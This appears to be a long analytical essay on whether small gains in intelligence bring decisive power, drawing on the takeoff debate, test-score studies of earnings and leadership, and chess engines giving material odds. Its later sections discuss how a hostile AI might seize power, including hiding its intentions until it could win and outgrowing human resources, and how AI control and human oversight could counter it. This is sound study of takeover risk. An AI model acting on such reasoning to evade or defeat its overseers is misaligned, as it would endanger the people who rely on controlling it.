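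Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, says that Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate. Humans are better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by much less than they are at building spacecraft. Christiano's argument explains this difference, which the simple comparison with apes leaves out.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length and finds it disappointing that such an influential claim has met with so little engagement. One reply to him, under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, argues that there obviously were such changes, or humans would not have evolved. It also argues that what matters is whether AI developers would overlook comparable changes as evolution did, which seems right.

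The history of language models gives evidence on both sides. The first widely released model trained to reason at length before answering came out in September 2024, and ten months later such models had reached Olympiad gold. This suggests that developers had left a powerful change unused for years. But people were already paying for earlier models, and measures such as the time horizon were already rising. AI was never as useless to its developers as a chimpanzee is to an engineering firm, so on this point Christiano's view fits the evidence better than the analogy with apes does.

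Yudkowsky applied the evolutionary record to machines because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, so he saw human intelligence as icing on a cake. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He allowed an exception if engineers matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building a similar mind, much as chess programs match people by other means. Language models seem to fit this exception because they learned from human writing before they could do much in the physical world. The order and spacing of steps in hominid evolution are therefore a poor guide to their progress.

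### More minds, faster minds and better minds

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to run more, faster, larger or better-designed minds. Hanson had modelled an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that their owners could duplicate at will. Yudkowsky thought this left out nearly everything interesting. He ranked quantity lowest, size and speed above it, and quality, meaning better algorithms, highest.

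Yudkowsky cited a 1999 internet chess game to show how poorly a group's ability scales with its size. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people in 62 moves, with about 5,000 of them voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have done alone, but it lost even though its voters had thousands of times as many brain cells as Kasparov. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to the need to share ideas in words. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and admitted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

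Speed is more useful than numbers because one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, whereas slow processors cannot share a job in which each step needs the result of the last. Yudkowsky thought that physics would allow a mind to run a million times as fast as a human brain, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. Yet he did not expect speed to matter most in practice. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, since they would still have to wait for a telescope.

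He ranked brain size above the number of brains for a similar reason, since the parts of one large brain exchange information far more easily than separate people do. He guessed that researchers with brains four times as large would achieve much more than four times as many ordinary researchers would. He put quality first because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. That argument depends on the comparison with apes, in which the effects of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of culture. He called the ranking informal and admitted that the claim about size involved "considerable handwaving".

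Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful whatever the marginal returns to intelligence are. If people could run algorithms like those of the human brain on computer chips, they could eventually have billions of minds as able as von Neumann's, all thinking faster than any person. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 would do as much thinking as 42 people. A thousand copies would do as much as 42,000 people, even though none would be cleverer than the original.

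A critic replied that this ignores the cost of running the copies and of retraining them for different jobs. The critic added that a thousand identical mathematicians would not be much use to an economy that depends on specialists, and that the first AIs of roughly human level would be better than people at some things and worse at others. Byrnes answered that copying a file costs a few cents at most, and that one copy could spend months learning chemical engineering while another learned accounting. He expected the change to take a couple of years.

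Byrnes has the stronger argument if computing is cheap enough, because his argument doesn't require a mind beyond the human range. But it does depend on how much of the work is thinking. A thousand fast copies of a physicist would still have to wait for the same particle accelerator, and they would spend a larger share of their time waiting than a human physicist does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, use both kinds of argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Their comparison is simpler than the one about energy and marginal returns. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as human brains and are several times smaller, but only humans have walked on the Moon, so a fairly small difference may take a mind past a threshold. They also describe advantages that machines would have in any case. Transistors switch far faster than neurons,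 and copying a trained AI takes very little time, while raising a person takes about two decades.

The claim that there was a threshold between apes and humans is easier to defend than the claim that returns to intelligence stayed high throughout hominid evolution. It is also compatible with the cultural account, because the threshold may have been the ability to accumulate knowledge. But it is not evidence of another threshold just above the most intelligent humans, which the forecast of a sudden, decisive advantage requires.

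## What higher ability brings people in pay, science and office

The first machine past the human range might be only slightly more able than the best people, so differences among people are a better guide to what it could do than differences between people and apes. The philosopher David Chalmers used one such difference in 2010 to argue that an intelligence explosion was likely unless something prevented it. His argument relies on the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and after 49 steps machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as people. If each gain is half the one before, as in Walsh's series, intelligence levels off instead.

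As evidence that the gains would not shrink, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought they differed relatively little in their capacity for design, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this evidence comes only from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall during a long process of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that the argument conflates intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. He also doubts that Turing's design capacity was only slightly above average, because his designs are evidence that it was far above average.

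The doubt about the size of the gap seems the most damaging, because without a separate measure of Turing's ability, we can't tell a small gap with steep returns from a large gap with proportional returns. The comparison also exaggerates Turing's effect, because the world would still have had computers without him. Konrad Zuse finished a programmable one in Berlin in 1941.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on the argument, Chalmers regretted that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his case might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher better than any existing teacher would also be better at training teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers pointed out that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. A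 defender can say that designing AI is different, but would then need evidence about AI design.

Good evidence on what higher ability brings people requires test scores from before they achieved anything and countable results from afterward. Researchers have both for large numbers of people.

### Science and invention

Finland tests its conscripts in their first weeks of military service. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) cites work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that matches the scores to patent filings. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the visuospatial part, which resembles an IQ test, were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median. The share rose all the way up the scale. The relationship is strong, although about 93 per cent of the top scorers were not inventors. Counting inventors also gives a trivial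 patent the same weight as an important one.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, concentrates on the top of the range. Its researchers gave the SAT, a university entrance test, to children of about twelve and followed the high scorers for decades. The test was meant for seventeen-year-olds, so it had questions hard enough to distinguish among very able children. Among those in the top 1 per cent of their age group, the top quarter by score later earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter.

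On an IQ scale, the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent runs from about 135 to 136.5, and the top quarter starts at about 142. The study therefore counts strongly against the popular idea that ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. It doesn't show that returns are steep, because IQ has no true zero, so nobody can say whether the extra patents are out of proportion to the extra ability. IQ scores can show only whether each further point brings more than the one before.

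Competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad are an even more select group, since each country sends at most six. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) found that people who excelled there as teenagers were especially capable of advancing knowledge later. Agarwal and Gaule followed thousands of competitors from 1981 to 2000, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018). With each additional point they scored, competitors were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, to be heavily cited and to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

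In a column that Thingfinder (2019) reposted, the two economists described this as small differences in talent accompanying sizeable differences in achievement. The differences in marks are small, but the hardest Olympiad problems are far harder than the easiest, so a few extra marks may reflect a large difference in talent.

A high score could also help a career directly, by raising a teenager's confidence or helping them get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test this directly for scores. They did find that circumstances matter a great deal, since competitors from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries.

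### Pay

Sweden also tested nearly all young men at about eighteen for military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages, although they earned about twice as much as the next 2 or 3 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023).

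Keuschnigg and his colleagues measured how able men at a given wage were. Returns to ability are about how much men of a given ability earn, and the two can differ greatly. The study therefore does not show that ability beyond an IQ of 115 earns nothing. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are exceptionally able and each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a top job, while the other 9,900 have a 1 per cent chance each. Exceptional ability multiplies a person's chances by ten, but on average the top jobs go to ten exceptional people and 99 others.

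Because of luck, the most successful people can be less able, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model of this by Denrell and Liu. Simulated people with fixed levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled would have succeeded nearly every time anyway, so early luck adds little to their total. Moderately skilled people are far more numerous, and some are lucky enough to reach the very top, where they outnumber the most skilled. The results look much like the Swedish data, even though greater skill always improves a person's chances in the model. Thijs Bol, who co-authored the Swedish study, told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role, as does the social environment a person is born into.

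The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) repeated the comparison with over 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above median earners, who scored half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 per cent. In both countries the relationship between ability and earnings was steepest near the top, whether the men were ranked by earnings or by ability.

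Terviö's earlier paper on Finland found that men's average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of test scores, and slightly faster above that. This steepening is clearer in euros, because the gaps between earners are wider at the top. Men who scored in the top 1 per cent spent 11 per cent of the years from age 35 to 45 among the top 1 per cent of all wage earners. That is eleven times the rate for wage earners in general, partly because men of that age earn more than most people.

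Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. Well-paid Swedes might take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records leave out. Or future high earners in Sweden might have tried less hard on the test, which men there took before their service. He suggested that the two economies might really reward ability differently, but he couldn't think of a mechanism for this.

The Finnish and Norwegian evidence is stronger on the shape of the curve, since it covers far more men and the results from the two countries match. But in all three countries, top earners are only moderately exceptional in ability. In Finland, 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners were in the highest of the test's nine bands. Such bands are also of little use for studying genius, because the top one includes everyone above an IQ of about 126, so a good engineer would get the same score as John von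 Neumann.

Pay can also rise when ability does not. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm used the Swedish scores to investigate why wages in finance had grown so much over recent decades. Neither the average finance worker nor the best had become more talented, and a higher market price for talent could not explain the increase. The paper concludes that finance workers were capturing more "rents", or earnings above what it would take to keep them in their jobs. Someone who inferred returns to ability from bankers' pay would have concluded that those returns had grown rapidly, even though the bankers were no abler.

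### Chief executives, politicians and managers

The forecast of a decisive advantage is about power, and wages are a poor measure of power. The head of a large company has power over thousands of people and billions in assets. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the Swedish tests to compare 26,000 chief executives with the rest of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. Their data included the men's cognitive scores, heights and psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

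| Median chief executive of a large Swedish company | Position among men in the population |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Top 17% |
| Cognitive ability, psychologists' rating and height combined | Top 5% |
| Income | Top 0.1% |

The top 17 per cent corresponds to an IQ of about 114 or higher. Adams and her colleagues found that the psychologists' rating predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. The three traits together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received. Among these executives, pay and company size rose with the traits in a nearly straight line, so there was no point at which a little more ability brought much more power.

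For every head of a large company, there were over a hundred managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median head but did not reach such a post during the seven years of the study. Most of them could not have, because there are so few posts. Others may not have wanted one. Science Norway reports that the researchers suggested many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. So the data probably understate what very able people could achieve if they all sought power. An AI that pursued a goal without minding long hours would not hold back for that reason.

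*Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, uses the same tests to study Sweden's local councillors and members of parliament. On average, the politicians were more intelligent than the people they represented and were rated better as leaders. This remained true when the researchers compared politicians with others from the same family, so a privileged upbringing cannot be the whole explanation. But the study is about who enters politics, so it does not show that more intelligent politicians get more done.

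Extra intelligence may even reduce a leader's influence. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a theory that Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985. Simonton assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation cleverer than they are. A leader further ahead loses followers by proposing solutions they can't understand or by seeming aloof. People cleverer than the leader are a threat because they can criticise the leader and take over. In one version of the theory, a leader's influence depends on the share of the group within one standard deviation below the leader, minus the share above the leader.

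If intelligence in the group follows a normal curve, the best position can be calculated. Let z be the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of the group below that point. The leader's influence is then

Φ(z) - Φ(z - 1) - (1 - Φ(z)),

which is greatest when z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2. At that point 31 per cent of the group are close enough below to follow the leader and 12 per cent are above, a difference of 19 points. A leader two standard deviations above average has only 2 per cent above, but also only 14 per cent close enough to follow.

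Antonakis and colleagues gave an IQ test to 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, and asked their subordinates, peers and bosses to rate their leadership. They estimated the subordinates' average IQ at about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings would peak at a manager IQ of 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The fall in ratings was clear above 128, according to the British Psychological Society. Very clever managers used good leadership styles less, but they did not use harmful ones more.

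The data matched the theory's fairly precise prediction, which is impressive. But the managers had already been promoted, which can distort comparisons among them. If a company promotes people who are either brilliant or good with colleagues, its brilliant managers will tend to be worse with colleagues, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. Antonakis and colleagues allowed for personality in their analysis, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The University of Lausanne also notes that the study measured how people perceived their leaders, not what the leaders achieved.

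Antonakis and colleagues cite research finding that more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but had won election by the narrowest margins. They also quote an older, cynical conclusion that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Higher intelligence may therefore improve performance in office even where it reduces the chance of being elected.

Simonton's theory also assumes that a leader cannot simplify a message for some listeners without seeming condescending to them or unsophisticated to everyone else. A machine that talks to each person separately would avoid this problem, which people face when they address a whole company at once.

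### Why small gaps can produce large results

In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested that some scientists publish many times as much as their colleagues because output depends on several factors multiplied together. To publish a paper, a scientist must find a good problem, work on it well, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write clearly, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. A scientist who is 25 per cent better than a colleague at each of these eight tasks would publish 1.25^8 times as much, or about six times. If the factors were added instead, the better scientist would publish only 25 per cent more.

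This may explain how people who differ only two- or threefold in simple capacities, as Wechsler found, can have such unequal careers. It could also make returns steep even if there is no threshold and genius is not a special quality.

The same mechanism could apply to AI. If developers improved a model by 25 per cent at all eight steps, its output would rise about sixfold, and a second such improvement would raise it to about 36 times the original. General training methods make such broad gains more likely. But one weak factor lowers the whole product. Models have designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A model that never finds a good problem will publish nothing worth reading, however good it is at the other seven steps, unless a person supplies the problem.

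Shockley's arithmetic also works only while every factor can keep growing. If each factor is the share of projects that get through one stage, a scientist who gets 80 per cent through each of the eight stages finishes about 17 per cent of projects. A colleague who is 25 per cent better at each stage finishes them all, about six times as many. No machine could finish a larger share, so returns would be steep within the human range and zero above it, though a machine could still work faster or take on harder problems.

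The economist Sherwin Rosen described a different mechanism in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for one excellent singer, and selling a recording to a million people costs little more than selling it to a thousand. If two recordings have the same price and one is 1 per cent better, most listeners may buy the better one, and its singer will earn many times as much as the other. Before recording, a singer could perform in only one hall at a time, so the second-best could still fill a hall in another town. Recording greatly increased the value of being slightly better, even though singers' voices had not changed.

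Rewards of this kind depend largely on rank. If the best singer retires, listeners switch to the second-best and lose 1 per cent in quality, while the second-best singer's income multiplies overnight with no change in ability. If both singers become 50 per cent better, listeners gain a great deal but the singers' shares of the market stay the same. The huge incomes of top performers are therefore weak evidence that small gains in ability greatly increase anything other than income. A Fields Medal is weak evidence for the same reason, since usually at most four people win one every four years, however good the other candidates are. In Shockley's model, by contrast, a scientist who improves produces more papers whether or not rivals improve.

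Something similar may apply to chief executives' pay. Adams and colleagues describe a theory in which the largest companies compete for the best executives. Suppose one executive can raise a company's profits by 0.5 per cent more than another. The difference is worth £5 million a year to a company that makes £1 billion, but only £50,000 to one that makes £10 million. A very large company may therefore pay millions for a difference in talent that barely changes its performance. The theory doesn't specify what the talent is, and the Swedish data suggest that most of it is not cognitive ability.

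AI companies, like singers, can gain a lot from being slightly better than their rivals, because copies of a model are cheap and customers can easily switch. A small lead might bring one company most of the revenue, but the company would lose that revenue just as easily if a rival's model became slightly better. A small lead would become permanent only if the winner could prevent another contest, as in a war or a seizure of power. This could happen even if returns to ability were modest, because the prize would go to whoever was ahead at the time. That possibility is a serious reason to worry about small leads, but it depends on how the contest works, and the achievements of gifted people are not evidence for it.

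Extending any of these curves beyond the most able humans is risky. People cannot copy themselves and have limited working hours, so human careers may understate what the same ability would bring a machine. Tests also have maximum scores. The language models that reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 scored 35 out of 42. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with a model proved the Riemann hypothesis. The seven remaining points could not have measured that improvement.

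## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

The careers of gifted people mix the effects of ability with those of money, schooling and luck. Handicapped chess separates ability from resources, because the players agree beforehand exactly how many pieces each side will have. In an odds game, the stronger player starts without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen. Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, gave such odds to amateurs and still beat them, according to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016). Odds games returned when chess programs, or engines, became too strong for anyone to want an even game with them. The handicap at which the two sides score equally shows how much missing material better play can make up for.

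### Komodo against grandmasters

On January 6 and 7, 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's ten best players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped write Komodo, announced the terms in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*. Each player had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Komodo started without a pawn in two games, and in another it started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. All three were draws. In the last game, Komodo had all its pieces but gave Nakamura three free moves at the start, and Komodo won.

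In April 2020 Komodo played six games without one of its knights against David Smerdon, a grandmaster rated 2,508. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* reports that Smerdon won five games to one. In *Komodo vs GM Smerdon knight odds match*, Kaufman described it as the first match in which a grandmaster accepted a knight in games slower than blitz (a few minutes per player). In the final game, both sides blocked the position with pawns, which left no tactics. Smerdon wrote in *Knight Slays Dragon* that this ended Komodo's chances.

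People who are ahead in material also benefit from exchanging pieces. On the usual scale a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full side has 39 points and a side without its queen has 30. If both sides then exchange their knights and bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent. In a 2015 match, a master named Neuman found this plan against Komodo and won three games in a row, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*. When Komodo then started only a pawn down, he lost in 34 moves.

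### Perfect replies and human ones

Komodo chose its moves as if the opponent would find every reply that its own search found, which Kaufman called "a poor assumption for a handicap game". Suppose an engine that is a queen down can either play a quiet move, which wins 5 per cent of the time, or set a trap with one correct reply. The engine always loses if the opponent finds that reply, and wins 80 per cent of the time otherwise. An engine that assumes perfect replies values the trap at zero and plays the quiet move. But if human opponents miss the correct reply 60 per cent of the time, the trap wins 48 per cent of games.

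The same trap would be a mistake in an even game against another engine, because that engine would find the right reply. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks among the three options at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, but has no advantage over an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

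The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. In 2024 they trained networks specifically for odds games. Leela started the training games without one knight, against an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The resulting versions avoid exchanges even when this worsens their position, and they choose pawn structures that people have little experience with.

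Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested how much the search matters. At the opponent's turns, an ordinary search spends most of its effort on the replies that have looked best so far, so the longer it runs, the closer it gets to a perfect defence. Joshi's version fixes the proportions in which it samples replies after a set number of visits, so weaker replies remain in the calculation.

Both versions played without a queen against the same opponent. The ordinary search won 23 per cent of its games when it examined 100 positions a move, 35 per cent at 800, and 25 per cent at 20,000. Joshi's version won 37, 58 and 82 per cent at the same settings. More computing makes such engines stronger in even games, but it eventually made the ordinary version weaker without a queen. With Joshi's search, 200 times the computing raised the ratio of wins to other results about eightfold, so returns to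 computing were still far less than proportional.

Exploiting human weaknesses may not explain the whole improvement. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argued that a player who is behind should avoid exchanges against any opponent, including another engine. He expected the odds versions to do better than ordinary engines in such games too, though by a smaller margin.

### Results since 2024

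| Date | Leela's opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Clock | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Blitz, mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
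| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara faced an ordinary network with its contempt setting turned on, and everyone after him faced networks trained for odds. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) points out, so the gap between their results shows that the change made a large difference. Leela won 14 of the 18 games in an unofficial match against Lenderman, whereas a later version of Komodo had won only 3 of 21 against grandmasters at the same speed and handicap.

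The human player's thinking time mattered as much as his strength. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass and Kaufman, 2025) reports that Benjamin, a former US champion, narrowly beat Leela when he had an hour for each game, while the same engine easily beat Caruana in three-minute games. Benjamin was rated 2,473 when he played, and Caruana was second in the world. Leela moved in a second or two throughout.

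The Jerusalem event is the best test in slow games, because prize money gave the players a reason to try hard and the organisers could rule out cheating. Players rated from 1,900 to 2,463 had an extra rook and an hour and a half each, but they won only 5 of 31 games and drew 8. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 92 per cent.

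By March 2026, Leela was playing blitz without its queen against opponents who started without a knight. It scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers let the players add one second per move to their clocks. Even then, Xiong was the only player to finish ahead of Leela, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts the average length of a win against Leela at more than 70 moves, so the extra time helped a great deal.

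### What a knight is worth in rating points

A handicap is worth the rating gap between two players whom it makes equal. Kaufman, who was rated about 2,400, estimated that he broke even against students rated about 1,800 when he started without a knight, so the knight was worth about 600 points. Without a handicap, a player rated 600 points higher has an expected score of about 0.97, so the extra knight raised a student's expected score from about 0.03 to 0.5.

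*When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, quotes his estimates for weaker players too.

| Rating of the player who gives a knight | Rating of an equal opponent | Value of the knight | Stronger player's expected score without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 97% |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 | 85% |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 76% |

Kaufman put the value of an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, and at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight rarely decides the game. In *Human odds games*, Kaufman estimated that, with about 10 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move, he would break even with a player rated 1,600 at rook odds and 1,000 at queen odds, which makes the rook worth 800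 points and the queen 1,400.

These values also depend on the time control. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in 3+2 games against the world's best players, but at only 2,321 in Jerusalem. About 500 points of that nearly 600-point difference reflect the usual improvement in human play when people have more time, so only about 100 seem specific to odds. Even that is uncertain, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

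The kind of opponent also matters. In Schröder's *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (2020), the engine Stockfish scored 57 per cent over 1,000 games played without a knight against engines rated below 2,800. Kaufman replied that it is much harder to give odds to an opponent who knows everything you know. His own results in *Some handicap results and conclusions* support this. When Komodo played a copy of itself, the lack of a single pawn beside the king was a 668-point handicap for Black, larger than the handicap of a missing knight for Kaufman against his students.

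### How far skill can replace material

A loss of 668 rating points means Black scored about 2 per cent. So an extra pawn nearly decides a game between equals at Komodo's level, while the best grandmasters can lose to Leela even with an extra rook if they have only three minutes. Leela's developers estimate that in slow games, knight odds would be fair against a player rated about 2,600 and rook odds against one rated about 2,400. Better play can therefore make up for more missing material against weak or hurried opponents than against strong ones with time to think.

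Skill cannot make up for missing pieces against an opponent who makes no mistakes, because even a perfect player will lose a lost position to correct play. But small error rates compound over a game, as they do in a long proof. If winning with an extra rook takes 70 moves, a player who makes a fatal mistake on 3 per cent of moves wins 12 per cent of the time, and one who does so on 1 per cent wins 49 per cent. Leela can raise these error rates by making the position harder, but it still depends on its opponent making some mistakes, as people do. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a study of cheating, found that players rated about 1,500 turned winning positions into wins less reliably than engines of the same strength.

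Leela also needs enough pieces to make the position complicated. In a discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess described losing repeatedly to Leela when it started without its queen, but beating it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. With only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, Leela could not avoid exchanges for long, and the reader could check its few threats one by one.

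The largest handicap that engines can give has grown quickly. Kaufman once estimated that Komodo could give a knight to a player rated about 2,000 at 45+15. The figure for Leela in slow games is now about 2,600. Some of Leela's developers expect it to eventually beat the best humans at rook odds in slow games. Blass doubts this in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, partly because people who lose one match will learn from it and do better in the next. Xiong's recovery after his first day fits this view, but the engines have also improved between matches.

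### Chess as a model of conflict

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* used games in which the chess engine Stockfish started with fewer pieces to answer an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss how the fight would go. The post's author, an amateur rated about 1,100, lost only one game in ten when Stockfish had no queen and broke about even when it had no bishops. When Stockfish was missing one rook, the author needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win, because the author's extra rook sat idle in its corner while Stockfish attacked elsewhere.

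The author concluded that enough extra resources can beat any advantage in intelligence. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI under human control might also be able to defeat it.

The experiment was a poor test of what a clever opponent can do without a queen, because it used Stockfish, which looks for the best move against perfect replies. One reader guessed that people could reliably beat any engine at queen odds, even after trillions of dollars of training. But by December 2025, a person needed to be close to international master level to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Reviewers on LessWrong later judged that this severely undermined the post's main result. The more general claim still holds, since some handicaps remain too large for Leela, but the author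 put the limit in the wrong place. Anyone who guesses today how large an advantage would keep people safe from a superhuman AI could make the same mistake.

The author acknowledged that real conflict differs from chess in ways that help the more intelligent side. It has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies. Resources can also grow. An AI that starts with 1 per cent of its opponents' resources and doubles its own every month overtakes them in the seventh month if theirs don't grow, whereas a chess player can gain material only by capturing pieces or promoting pawns. One reader added that an AI able to hide its intentions would wait until it could win. Another asked why the AI should be the side with fewer resources, since companies may give it plenty of money and machines.

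Other differences favour people. Leela's odds networks learned from many practice games against imitations of human players, and its developers could keep adjusting the program after defeats. An AI trying to seize power could not practise against real governments in this way, and might get only one attempt. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an essay on AI control (the study of how to use AIs safely even if they are hostile) that lists this lack of practice among an AI's main disadvantages. Leela's record in Jerusalem was impressive for a player without a rook, but it failed to win 13 of its 31 games. An AI that expected similar odds, and expected people to shut it down if it failed, would have a strong reason not to try.

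People in a real conflict could also change the rules, for instance by cutting off the AI's computers, and could use other AIs to check their plans. The players in Jerusalem had to find every move themselves. If an ordinary engine had advised them, they would almost certainly have won with the extra rook.

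## Persuasion and forecasting, where a low ceiling was predicted

Chess has exact rules, and a program can practise it millions of times, so skill at chess may be a poor guide to tasks that bring power over people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They reject the drawing that ranks species along a line of intelligence, and argue that the relevant property is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they would compare a machine with people who use AI.

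*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will far surpass people, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. At many others, it argues, there is a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance and cannot be removed, and people are already close to this limit. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later said that opposed worldviews can each seem tautological to those who hold them, which makes it valuable to have two predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

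Persuasion and forecasting matter a great deal to the claim that intelligence brings control. A machine with no body and no legal rights may need people to act for it, and its plans depend on how governments and companies will respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they hope to stop those capabilities from turning into power. That would be much easier if even a very capable machine could neither persuade people to help it nor foresee what they would do.

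### What makes a model persuasive

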